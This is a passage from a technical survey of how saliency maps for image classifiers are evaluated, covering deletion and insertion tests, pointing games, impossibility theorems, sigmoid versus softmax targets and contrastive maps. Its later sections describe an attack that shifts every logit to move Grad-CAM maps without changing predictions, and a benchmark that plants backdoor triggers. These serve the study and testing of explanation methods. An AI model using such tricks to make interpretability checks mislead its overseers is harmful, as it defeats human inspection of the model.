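Deletion and insertion are the most popular faithfulness tests, according to Picard and colleagues. Both begin by ranking the pixels from most to least important. Deletion replaces them with a filler in that order and records the label's score after each step. Insertion starts from an image made only of filler and restores the pixels in the same order. For an image of d pixels, the averages are:

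Deletion_c = (1/d) Σ_i s_c(image with the top i pixels replaced)

Insertion_c = (1/d) Σ_i s_c(filler with the top i pixels restored)

Here s_c is the score for label c, and i runs from 1 to d. A good ranking gives a low deletion value and a high insertion value. In practice, software deletes or inserts many pixels at each step to save time.

For the horse label in the toy network, the deletion test on the exact map removes the horse first and the person second. The confidence score falls to 0.50, then to 0.27, and stays there as the empty corners are removed, so the deletion score, which is the average, is 0.33. The tidy map gives the person and the empty corners the same value of 0, so its deletion score is between 0.33 and 0.44, depending on how the software breaks the tie. Highlighting only the horse therefore does not improve the tidy map's deletion score.

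Both tests use only the pixels' order of importance. A map with values of 3 and 1 gets the same score as one with values of 3 and 2.9, so the tests can't confirm that a quarter of the evidence came from the person.

Deletion tests can also give misleading results if the software discards signs. The exact map for "person" is −1 on the horse and 3 on the person, so the test should remove the horse last, which gives a deletion score of 0.33. Taking absolute values moves the horse to second place. Removing it at that point raises the person score, and the deletion score worsens to 0.44. Negative values matter most when an image contains several labelled objects.

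Deletion and insertion apply directly to any label, but they track only one label's score at a time. Elisha and colleagues point out that they do not measure whether a map separates one class from a similar one. Their alternative for two classes, the Contrastive Contrastivity Score, starts from a map of why the classifier scored class B above class A. It removes the highest-ranked 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averages the probability of A minus the probability of B. A high value means that the removed regions favoured B. The score uses softmax probabilities, which treat A and B as mutually exclusive, whereas both labels may be correct in a multi-label image.

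### How the filler changes the ranking of methods

In a paper dated June 2024 and released in December 2025, Picard and colleagues tested whether the choice of filler changes how deletion and insertion rank methods. They applied more than 15 methods to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and computed deletion scores on over 2,000 validation images. Their 11 fillers included black, average colours, random noise, shuffled pixels, and images with scrambled frequencies. The deletion ranking changed greatly from one filler to another. They found the same instability in a vision transformer, using nine fillers and 6,000 explanations.

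A linear classifier with two input pixels reproduces the effect. The pixel values are 4 and 1, and their weights are 1 and 2. Setting a pixel to 0 lowers the logit by 4 for the first pixel and 2 for the second, so the best ranking puts the first pixel on top, as Input×Gradient does. If the filler instead darkens each pixel by 0.5, the logit falls by 0.5 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. The best ranking for the same classifier and image then puts the second pixel on top, as the plain gradient does.

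Picard and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. With a filler of zero, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible deletion score. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best when the test adds noise to the pixels instead. But their noise lies between 0 and 1, so it brightens pixels on average, and the order that lowers the logit fastest should be the reverse of the gradient's. Their conclusion that the filler decides which method scores best still holds, because the best order under noise depends only on the weights, while with a filler of zero it also depends on the pixel values.

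On the ResNet-50, insertion gave a much steadier ranking across the 11 fillers and 14,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues attribute this to a different fault, which is that insertion begins with an image unlike any in the training set and favours whichever method most quickly makes it resemble the training images. They measured resemblance as the distance, in the network's own features, to the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images very far from the training set, while most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to it. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as other researchers had proposed, did not stabilise the ranking either.

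A good filler should remove information without making the image strange. None of the standard fillers did both well, and the ones that removed more information also produced stranger images. A generative model can fill the gap with plausible content, but this may leave the evidence in place. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow.

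Picard and colleagues instead searched for an image that makes a given network's activations zero just before its final layer. This image was a better compromise than the standard fillers. In a sigmoid classifier, however, the scores for such an image depend only on the final layer's biases, which in the toy network would put "person" exactly on the threshold of 0.5.

Elisha and colleagues also tried several fillers, including blur and noise, for their own metrics and reported that the trends stayed the same. The two findings are compatible because they concern different metrics and sets of methods. A deletion ranking based on a single filler is still weak evidence.

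### Faithfulness correlation

Faithfulness correlation uses the sizes of the map's values as well as their order. It hides a random set S of pixels, adds up their importance φ, and records the drop in the label's score. After many repetitions, it calculates the correlation between the two lists of numbers:

FC_c = corr( Σ_(i in S) φ_i , s_c(image) − s_c(image with S hidden) )

A value of 1 means the map's totals rise and fall in exact proportion to the effects of hiding pixels. A value near 0 means the map does not predict those effects.

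With the logit as the score and every pair of the four positions hidden in turn, the toy network's exact horse map has a faithfulness correlation of 1, and the tidy map has 0.94. The difference is small because the horse provides most of the evidence in both. For "person", discarding the minus sign on the horse lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.82.

This test also applies to each label separately, and all labels can share the same altered images. But its result depends on the filler, the number of hidden pixels and the number of repetitions, as the 2026 benchmark below illustrates.

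### The pointing games

The pointing game, the simplest localisation test, records a hit if the map's brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object. The energy pointing game (EPG) uses the whole map:

EPG_c = (importance inside the object's box or outline) / (total importance)

Both tests apply directly to photographs with several labels if someone has marked each object. A uniform map's energy-based pointing game (EPG) score equals the share of the image that the object covers, so a large horse has an advantage over a small dog. Reporting that share beside each label's EPG score makes the comparison fairer.

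The grid pointing game (GridPG) needs no boxes, because researchers join images of different classes into a grid and measure the share of a class's positive importance that falls in its own cell. Danese and colleagues used this kind of test on groups of four photographs, as described earlier.

GridPG arranges single-label photographs in a grid to make images with several labels, so it is useful for testing whether maps are class-specific. However, the grids don't reproduce the way objects in real photographs overlap or predict one another. The test also assumes that a class's evidence lies in its own cell. The toy photograph is a two-by-two grid, and its exact horse map scores only 0.75 because a quarter of the positive evidence for the horse comes from the person. The tidy map scores 1. The exact person map also scores 1, because the test ignores its negative value on the horse.

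The pointing games can check faithfulness only when researchers know which pixels the classifier used, for example because they planted a backdoor during training.

| Test | What it needs | Use with several labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | Access to the weights | Direct, one label at a time |
| Label randomisation | A second training run | Direct, one label at a time |
| Deletion and insertion | A ranking and a filler | Direct, but each curve follows one label |
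| Faithfulness correlation | Map values and a filler | Direct, with shared altered images |
| Pointing game and EPG | A box or outline for each label | Direct |
| GridPG | Single-label images | Only on artificial grids |

### A benchmark across eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues asked whether a ranking of methods obtained on a convolutional network also holds for vision transformers. Besides a ResNet-50 and a standard ViT-B/16, their eight networks included transformers that restrict attention to local windows (Swin-B), combine attention with convolutions (MobileViT-v2) or use a cheaper linear form of attention (two sizes of EfficientViT). The images, the choice of target and the settings of the tests were the same for all networks. The results for Grad-CAM show how far the tests disagree:

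| Network | Pointing game | EPG | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.016 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | −0.001 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.033 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | −0.045 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.054 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | −0.001 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.042 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.041 |

The perfect pointing-game scores are less impressive than they look because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so any map with a peak near the centre will usually score a hit. The EPG column uses exact outlines, which cover 18%, and even the best maps put about 40% of their importance outside them. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added, equalled or beat Grad-CAM's EPG on five of the eight networks.

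Grad-CAM failed on EfficientViT by either measure. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention lets every position draw on the whole image, which flattens the last feature maps. In support, they measured 20 images and found that EfficientViT's features varied about half as much across the image as Swin-B's. Grad-CAM++'s pointing-game score fell from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16, where it also became very sensitive to small changes in the image. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the unstable denominator that Lerma and Lucas had criticised, and argue that the problem arises when attention connects every token to every other.

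The ranking of methods by pointing game score varied between networks, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Results on a ResNet are therefore weak evidence about which method will localise well on a transformer. The networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so some of the differences may be due to size rather than architecture.

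Faithfulness correlation gave no usable ranking. Across 11 methods and all eight networks, its averages ranged only from −0.072 to +0.085. Nishankar and colleagues applied a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each network and checks whether the rankings agree across networks more than expected by chance. The p-value for faithfulness correlation was 0.57, so there was no sign of a consistent order, compared with 0.00015 for the pointing game. The test excluded attention rollout and AttnLRP, which ran on only one network.

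The settings probably explain much of this result. Each correlation came from only 20 repetitions, and each repetition hid 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than 0.5%. Correlations between unrelated lists of 20 numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23. The reported spread between images was 0.22 to 0.25, about what chance would give.

Nishankar and colleagues call the averages statistical noise because they are much smaller than this spread. That comparison is too strict, because averaging over 1,000 images should reduce the random error to about 0.007 if the images' errors are independent. Some differences within one network may therefore be real, but all of them are tiny, and which methods do better varies between networks. The researchers limit their conclusion to this configuration and recommend fillers that keep images realistic.

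A second measure, faithfulness estimate, separated the methods a little better but changed sign between networks. For Grad-CAM it was 0.229 on the ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. The measure's p-value was 0.011 before correction for testing five measures and 0.055 after, which Nishankar and colleagues treat as inconclusive. They also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, so a method got no credit for showing which regions counted against a class.

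### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Better test settings cannot remove every limit on what a map can reveal. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model's output responds to small changes in one feature, such as a pixel's brightness. The user sees only the feature's importance value and has to decide between two possibilities, for example that the output rises or that it stays flat. Their theorem has four premises:

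1. The method satisfies completeness, so the importance values add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline.
2. The method satisfies linearity. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the value that the method would assign to its own function alone.
3. The baseline includes values of the feature outside the small range that the user is asking about. A black baseline does so for any pixel that is not close to black.
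4. The class of possible models is flexible enough to contain models that behave in either of the two ways inside the range and take various piecewise-linear shapes outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, satisfy the first two premises. The theorem then says that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

When a test decides between two possibilities about a model, specificity is the probability of accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the first when the second is true. Both are worst-case values across the models considered. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no way of interpreting the importance value can guarantee better results than guessing.

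The idea behind the proof can be shown with one feature. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 1 and a baseline of 0, and three models each output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image. The first model's output rises steadily. The second's reaches 1 at a brightness of 0.5 and stays flat. The third's rises to 2 at 0.5, then falls and is still falling at a brightness of 1. Completeness gives the pixel an importance of 1 in all three models, but brightening it slightly would raise the first model's output, leave the second's unchanged and lower the third's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can combine any importance value with any local behaviour.

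Increasing a feature with a positive value may not raise the score, and the score may still depend on a feature whose value is zero. This limitation applies to recourse, where a user wants to know which way to change a feature, and to the search for spurious features such as a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem does not cover several uses of maps. The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it answers the question correctly when the changes are small enough. Linear models do not meet the fourth premise, and most methods describe them correctly. For example, the final step of the toy network is linear, so its HiResCAM values reliably describe the channels. The third premise also fails if the user asks what happens when a pixel changes all the way to the baseline. In the one-pixel example, Integrated Gradients answers that question exactly. With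 many pixels it may not, because the effect of one pixel can depend on the others.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence on whether worst-case results are relevant to networks that people actually train. For a simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested 20 examples per network. On simple tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could beat SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

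On images, all five methods performed close to chance. The theorem doesn't explain why the gradient failed there, so the image result is not specific evidence against completeness. The researchers varied individual pixels, whereas users of importance maps mostly look at larger regions. A single pixel may have too little effect for any method to measure well.

### Correlated features and retraining

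In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when two features usually occur together, no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stable when someone retrains the model, and complete. A complete ranking here orders every pair of features without ties, which is different from the completeness of Integrated Gradients. The proof's main premise is that equally good models can rank two correlated features in opposite orders. A complete ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one model to the other, so it cannot be stable.

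If every photograph used to train the toy network contains both a horse and a person, and the two produce equal channel responses, horse weights of (3, 1) and (1, 3) fit the training photographs equally well. Both also give the example photograph a horse logit of 3. The exact map is brightest on the horse for the first network and on the person for the second. Both maps are faithful, so a user who expected them to match would be wrong to blame the method.

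Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. Their theorem is about the overall importance of features in a model, and their experiments mostly use tabular data, so the 68% does not apply to maps of single images. Averaging would also describe a group of networks instead of the one in use, so it would be of little help to someone who wants to know why a particular classifier reported "horse".

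An older result, by Srinivas and Fleuret in 2019, rules out a different combination. As Caraker and colleagues summarise it, an attribution cannot be complete, meaning that its values add up to the logit, and also depend only weakly on the input. In a linear classifier, for example, the gradient is the same for every image, but values that add up to the logit must change whenever the logit does.

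### Replies to the theorems

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a user can infer from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Some later summaries make it sound broader. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that no method can have both properties, but Integrated Gradients does. Sarpong and Commey take it to mean that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

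One response to the theorem is to drop some of the properties it assumes. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a main motivation for a method whose scores do not have to add up to the prediction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness and sensitivity too restrictive and keeps only linearity. It starts with indicator functions, which are simple enough to explain with confidence, and adds up the explanations of many of them to explain a full model. Neither method satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions, but that alone does not make its maps faithful, because a method that returns random numbers does not satisfy them either.

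Sarpong and Commey reply that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers. This is reasonable for questions such as how to divide the credit between two dogs that provide the same evidence. But experiments can settle some disagreements. For example, once the user has chosen a filler, they can measure whether hiding the person lowers the horse score.

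Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. They find that this can outperform more complex attribution methods. A map can still suggest which regions to hide.

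## Sigmoid, softmax and the score being explained

A map for the label "horse" can explain either the horse logit or the confidence score that the classifier computes from it. In a sigmoid classifier, the choice often makes no visible difference. In a softmax classifier, it can move the brightest point from one object to another, because each softmax score depends on the logits of all the classes. The training loss matters for the same reason, since cross-entropy (CE), unlike binary cross-entropy (BCE), leaves part of every logit undetermined.

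### The sigmoid rescales a gradient map

The sigmoid score for label c is p_c = σ(z_c), and the slope of the sigmoid at that point is p_c(1 − p_c). By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to a pixel or channel response x is

∂p_c/∂x = p_c(1 − p_c) · ∂z_c/∂x

The factor p_c(1 − p_c) has the same value across the whole image. Plain gradients, Input×Gradient, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM use the gradient at a single image, so switching from the logit to the sigmoid score multiplies the map by this factor. For "horse" in the toy network, the factor is 0.045. The HiResCAM values of 3 on the horse and 1 on the person become 0.136 and 0.045, and the logit and sigmoid maps are identical after the usual rescaling to the range 0 to 1.

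Before rescaling, the factor affects the size of the map's values. It is largest (0.25) at a score of 0.5 and shrinks as the score approaches 0 or 1. For "person" it is 0.105, so the person map peaks at 0.315, more than twice the peak of the horse map, although both logit maps peak at 3. If the logit is above about 18, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the score to exactly 1, which makes the factor 0 and the map blank. Explaining the logit avoids both problems.

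SmoothGrad is a partial exception because each noisy copy of the image has its own factor. Copies with scores near 0.5 therefore count more than copies with scores near 0 or 1.

### Larger changes to the image

Occlusion compares two images whose logits may lie on very different parts of the sigmoid curve. In the toy occlusion table, deleting the horse lowers the horse logit by 3 and deleting the person lowers it by 1. The same deletions lower the horse's sigmoid score by 0.45 and 0.07. The person's importance falls from a third of the horse's to about a sixth because the sigmoid is almost flat where its output is near 1. LIME, RISE and Shapley values depend on the choice of score in the same way.

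A drop in the logit measures how much evidence the region provided, while a drop in the score measures the effect on the number shown to the user. When the classifier is very confident, removing a lot of evidence can barely change the score. If something else in the photograph added 10 to the horse logit, deleting the horse would still lower the logit by 3 but would lower the score by only 0.00004.

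Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path of images, and the sigmoid's factor changes at each step. If the logit's gradient stays constant along the path, as it does for the channel responses in the toy network, the map for the score is still proportional to the map for the logit. With an empty scene as the baseline, the horse score rises by 0.68, and Integrated Gradients divides that rise between the horse and the person in the same 3 to 1 ratio as for the logit.

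In a deep network the gradient usually changes along the path, so the map's shape can change too. Suppose a logit starts at −2 and two regions each add 4 to it, one in the first half of the path and the other in the second. A map of the logit gives each region 4. A map of the sigmoid score gives the first region 0.76, because the score rises from 0.12 to 0.88. It gives the second region only 0.12, because that region's contribution comes after the score has already reached 0.88.

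### The softmax subtracts the other classes

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of a softmax score:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_i p_i · ∂z_i/∂x)

The sum covers all classes, including c, and varies across the image, so the map of a softmax score is generally not a rescaled copy of the logit map.

If the toy network applied a softmax to its logits, the scores would be 0.73 for horse, 0.27 for person and 0.005 for dog. The HiResCAM maps would change as follows:

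| Label | Logit map, on the horse | Logit map, on the person | Softmax map, on the horse | Softmax map, on the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 3 | 1 | 0.79 | −0.39 |
| Person | −1 | 3 | −0.78 | 0.39 |
| Dog | 0.5 | 0 | −0.007 | −0.008 |

With softmax, the person counts against "horse" even though it raises the horse logit, because it raises the person logit by more. The horse and person maps are almost exact opposites, since those two classes share more than 99% of the probability. The horse map is a reasonable answer to "why a horse rather than a person?", but in a photograph of both it would wrongly suggest that the person made the network less likely to report a horse.

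Rearranging the formula makes the comparison with the sigmoid clearer:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c(1 − p_c) · (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_(s≠c) α_s · ∂z_s/∂x), where α_s = p_s / (1 − p_c)

The factor in front is the same as for the sigmoid, and the bracket is the gradient of the log-odds, ln(p_c / (1 − p_c)). For a sigmoid score, the log-odds is the logit, while for a softmax score, the gradient of the log-odds is the gradient of the class's logit minus a weighted average of the gradients of the other classes' logits.

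The log-odds also helps when a softmax score is close to 1, where the factor is close to 0 and the gradient almost vanishes. Because of this vanishing gradient, Lerma and Lucas suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, though they generally prefer softmax scores because the training loss depends on them. Using the log-odds would remove the small factor and keep the comparison with other classes.

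They also tried the logarithm of the softmax score. In their example, this made almost no difference to Grad-CAM but visibly changed a related method that averages gradients along a path. The chain rule predicts both results. Taking the logarithm multiplies the gradient by 1/p_c, which is fixed for a single image but changes from step to step along a path.

### A shift that leaves the softmax unchanged

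Adding the same amount t to every logit has no effect on softmax scores, because the extra factor cancels:

e^(z_c + t) / Σ_i e^(z_i + t) = e^t · e^(z_c) / (e^t · Σ_i e^(z_i)) = p_c

The amount added to every logit can differ from image to image. For example, adding the same vector v to every class's weights in the final layer adds Σ_d v_d · f_d to every logit. This leaves the softmax scores and the CE loss unchanged for every possible image, but the class activation map of every class gains the same term, Σ_d v_d · A_d(i,j).

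Adding (0, 5) to the weights of all three labels in the toy network has this effect:

| Label | Logit, before and after | Softmax score, before and after | Sigmoid score, before and after | New map on the horse | New map on the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 3 → 8 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.95 → 0.9997 | 3 | 6 |
| Person | 2 → 7 | 0.27 → 0.27 | 0.88 → 0.9991 | −1 | 8 |
| Dog | −2 → 3 | 0.005 → 0.005 | 0.12 → 0.95 | 0.5 | 5 |

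The peak of the horse map moves from the horse to the person, although a softmax classifier with the new weights makes exactly the same predictions. A sigmoid classifier with these weights would predict a dog, and its BCE loss for the photograph would rise from 0.30 to 3.05. Training with BCE would therefore tend to remove the shift, but training with CE would not.

Setpal and Liu prove more generally that adding any single grid of values to every class's HiResCAM map leaves the softmax scores unchanged. If the grid sums to zero, the logits do not change either, so BCE does not remove every ambiguity. For example, if two channels always respond equally strongly, moving weight from one to the other changes the map but not the logits or the sigmoid scores.

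The proof shows that a large shift is possible, but not that training normally produces one. In plain gradient descent with CE, each step changes the weights of class c in proportion to (p_c − y_c) · f. These changes sum to zero over all classes, so the average weight vector keeps its initial value, which is close to zero when there are many classes and the starting weights are small and random. Measurement is therefore needed to tell whether a particular network has a large shared part.

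### An attack on logit maps

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) change a network's maps without changing its predictions. They took a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet and summed the responses of all channels at the top-left position of its last pooling layer. They then added 10 times this sum to every logit. Because every logit shifted by the same amount, the softmax scores stayed the same for every image. In their examples, Grad-CAM maps of the logits for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog all moved to the top-left corner, while maps of the softmax scores did not change.

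The corner maps are slightly surprising because Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the whole grid. The added term should therefore raise every channel's weight equally and brighten the places with the strongest total response. HiResCAM would confine the extra importance to the corner. The software may have departed from the standard formula, but with either method the added term changes the logit map without changing the scores.

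The attack does not require altering images or retraining the network, so anyone who can upload a network to a public repository could carry it out. Testing the predictions would not expose the attack, and further training would not remove it, because the loss does not depend on the added term.

Lerma and Lucas distinguish this from a classifier that recognises horses by a watermark, whose map correctly highlights the watermark. In the attacked network, the corner affects the final scores no more than it did before the attack. The same modification to a sigmoid classifier would raise every label's score, so running it on a few ordinary photographs would reveal the change.

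### Contrastive maps

Subtracting the maps of other classes from the target class's map cancels anything that all the maps share. In 2022, Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang proposed a version called class-contrastive back-propagation, which weights the other classes by the α_s defined above. Most gradient methods can compute it by starting the backward pass from the softmax score instead of the logit.

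*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* repeated the main experiments with new code. The first experiment made tiny changes to the pixels in the direction given by each map, using nine ImageNet networks. Changes based on the contrastive map raised the softmax score and the accuracy, while changes based on the plain logit gradient mainly raised the logit. The reproduction also corrected the published update equations and found that the original experiment had allowed changes three times as large as the original paper stated.

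The second experiment tested a VGG-16 network, trained on 200 bird species, on photographs where the runner-up species had a probability above 10%. The top species initially had, on average, 71% of the top two species' combined probability. Blurring everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive raised this share to 75% with the logit map and 86% with the contrastive map. For the runner-up, the share rose from 29% to 46% with the logit map and 76% with the contrastive map. The reproduction describes this result as expected, since the test measures relative probability and the contrastive map explains the softmax probability.

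The advantage mostly disappeared when one class dominated. In photographs where the runner-up had a probability below 10%, keeping the positive regions left the top species with a probability of 98% under both methods. The reproduction also tried vision transformers, where most of the Grad-CAM maps appeared unrelated to the image. Gradient-weighted rollout highlighted rice for one food class and noodles for another, and the contrastive version gave more detail.

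For the bird classifier, subtracting the plain average of the other classes' maps gave almost the same result as subtracting nothing. If the maps had shared a large component, subtracting the average would have removed it and visibly changed the result. The classifier therefore seems to have had little shared shift, although the published comparison shows only four images.

ContrastiveCAM, the method of Setpal and Liu, does this for one pair of classes at a time:

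C_(c,s)(i,j) = H_c(i,j) − H_s(i,j)

In the toy network, the map for horse against person is 4 on the horse and −2 on the person. The map for horse against dog is 2.5 on the horse and 1 on the person. Adding (0, 5) to each class's weights changes neither map, because the extra 5 on the person cancels in the subtraction.

These maps also determine the softmax score, which depends only on differences between logits:

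p_c = 1 / Σ_s e^(−(z_c − z_s))

Setpal and Liu assume a final layer without biases, so the values of each contrastive map add up to a logit difference. With the toy network's biases included, the horse logit exceeds the person logit by 1 and the dog logit by 5, so the horse's softmax score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1) + e^(−5)) = 0.73. A position with a value of zero in every pairwise map contributes nothing to this score. DiffGradCAM, an earlier method, subtracts Grad-CAM maps instead, so it lacks this exact link to the score.

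A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 such maps for each class. ContrastiveCAM can combine them by subtracting the average map of all classes from the class's own map. This removes any shared shift but gives each other class a weight of only 0.1%, so the result explains little about why a husky scored higher than a similar breed. The probability-weighted version gives most of the weight to the closest competing classes.

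This correction is unnecessary for sigmoid logits. Since σ(z) = e^z / (e^z + e^0), each label's score is the same as a softmax over two options, "present" with a logit of z and "absent" with a fixed logit of 0. The map for "absent" is zero everywhere, so subtracting it changes nothing. Setpal and Liu make this point for classifiers with one sigmoid output, and it applies separately to each label of a multi-label classifier. Subtracting another label's map, as MinMax-CAM does, is meant to separate labels that are both present.

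### Logits and probabilities in a backdoor benchmark

To compare the two target scores experimentally, researchers need to know which pixels the classifier used. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, achieve this by planting a backdoor:

1. Add a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some training images and give those images a chosen wrong label.
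2. Train the classifier until the trigger reliably produces that label.
3. Compute a map for the wrong label on an image with the trigger.
4. Replace the pixels that the map ranks highest with the same pixels from the clean image.
5. Record how often the classifier still gives the wrong label and how much of the trigger the map found.

A good map highlights the trigger, so replacing the highest-ranked pixels with those from the clean image restores the correct prediction. This also avoids the grey squares and black areas that make the images in most deletion tests unnatural.

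Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and ImageNet. Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which also includes gradients from the network's biases, did better explaining softmax probabilities. Integrated Gradients and related methods did better with logits. For the remaining gradient methods, the better choice varied, although they generally located the trigger better with logits.

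The gap between the two targets narrowed as the number of classes increased. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the softmax spreading probability over more classes. But the collections also differ in image size and content, so the comparison does not isolate the number of classes.

They also tested contrastive outputs. These performed about as well as the better of the two targets for FullGrad and the integration methods, but worse for Grad-CAM and the plain gradient methods. The Grad-CAM result is odd because the probability-weighted contrast and the softmax score have proportional gradients, so they should give the same ranking of pixels. The difference may come from the type of contrast or from the implementation.

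All these classifiers used a softmax, so the advice to explain probabilities with Grad-CAM does not apply to multi-label classifiers that use a sigmoid, where Grad-CAM's maps for the logit and the probability differ only in scale. The preference for logits with Integrated Gradients could still be relevant because a sigmoid can change the shape of its maps, but the benchmark did not test this.

### Retraining only the last layer

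The loss used to train the final layer can affect maps even when the rest of the network stays the same. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze several pre-trained networks and trained two new final layers, called probes, on each. They used CE for one probe and BCE for the other, then computed maps for both. Most of the networks had learned without class labels, through the self-supervised methods DINO, MoCov2 and BYOL. CLIP had learned from images paired with text.

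The main localisation test was GridPG, which measures how much of a class's positive importance falls on its own photograph in an artificial grid. These are the results for ResNet-50 networks with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP):

| Earlier training | GridPG with CE | GridPG with BCE | Accuracy with CE | Accuracy with BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% | 67.5% | 66.9% |
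| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | – | – |
| With class labels | 9% | 32% | 75.5% | 75.6% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the maps became much more class-specific. Integrated Gradients and LIME also improved on every network. Score-CAM improved less on the three self-supervised networks, by 1.8, 2.4 and 11.7 percentage points.

Gairola and colleagues suggest that the shift is responsible. To illustrate this, they built two probes whose weights differ by the same vector for every class. The probes give identical softmax scores for every image, but LRP maps for the class "bighorn" scored 65.7% on GridPG with one and 11.9% with the other. BCE does not leave the weights free to shift in this way, and it also discourages weights that raise the logits of absent classes, so a BCE probe should rely more on class-specific features.

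The illustration shows that a shift can cause a large difference, but not that a shift caused the differences in the table. The Grad-CAM results give some reason to doubt that it did. On the self-supervised ResNets, BCE did not consistently improve Grad-CAM or Input×Gradient maps. Grad-CAM maps became more compact with DINO but less compact with MoCov2 and BYOL. A shared shift in the weights also changes Grad-CAM maps, so if it fully explained the differences, removing it should have improved those maps more consistently.

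Subtracting the average class weights from a CE probe would test whether the shift causes its lower GridPG, because this removes the shared part of the weights and leaves every softmax score unchanged. If GridPG then rose to the level of the BCE probe, the shift would be the cause. If not, training with the two losses must have led the probes to rely on different features.

For transformers, Gairola and colleagues used the method of Chefer and colleagues, among others. On a transformer trained with class labels, replacing CE with BCE raised the GridPG score by 15.7 points. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with bounding boxes, the energy pointing game score rose by only 1.1 points. The larger gain may therefore reflect better separation of several classes in a grid more than better localization of one object in a natural scene.

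They also report gains of 0.4 to 4.8 points for attention rollout. Plain rollout never uses the final layer, so retraining that layer cannot change its maps. The researchers may have used a version that includes gradients, or the two probes may have received different test images. Until the cause is clear, gains of a few points for the other transformer methods are weak evidence that the loss has an effect.

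Better localisation did not always come with greater faithfulness. On conventional networks, predictions stayed more stable with BCE for LRP when the researchers removed the least important pixels first, but results for the other methods were mixed.

The form of the final classifier also mattered. Gairola and colleagues replaced the single layer with up to three B-cos layers, which reduce a unit's output when its input and weights point in different directions. With Integrated Gradients on the DINO network, GridPG rose from 70% to 89% and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. Ordinary three-layer classifiers also improved accuracy but often lowered GridPG. Each of these changes produces a new classifier, so none improves the explanation of one already in use.

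### The opposite finding for class activation maps

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Class Re-Activation Maps for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, reached the opposite conclusion about BCE. They used class activation maps as the first rough outlines of objects, so that they could train with only image-level labels. They report that maps from BCE-trained classifiers often spread onto an object of a similar class or cover only part of the correct object.

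The first comparison of the losses used COCO photographs with a single label, about 20% of the training set. With all 80 classes, BCE and softmax CE produced equally accurate classifiers, but the maps from CE matched the objects better. The difference was greater for classifiers trained only on five easily confused hoofed animals, such as horses and cows.

Chen and colleagues explain this by the gradients during training. Suppose a photograph shows a horse, and the logits for horse and cow are both about 10. BCE, averaged over the two classes, pushes the cow logit down with a strength of about 0.5 but hardly changes the horse logit, because the horse score is already near 1. CE pushes the cow logit down and the horse logit up, each with a strength of 0.5. If both logits are about −10, BCE raises the horse logit and hardly changes the cow logit, while CE again changes both. CE therefore keeps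 training the network to separate the two animals in both cases.

A softmax does not suit photographs with several labels, so their method, ReCAM, uses both losses:

1. Train a multi-label classifier with BCE as usual.
2. Compute a class activation map for each label present in a training image.
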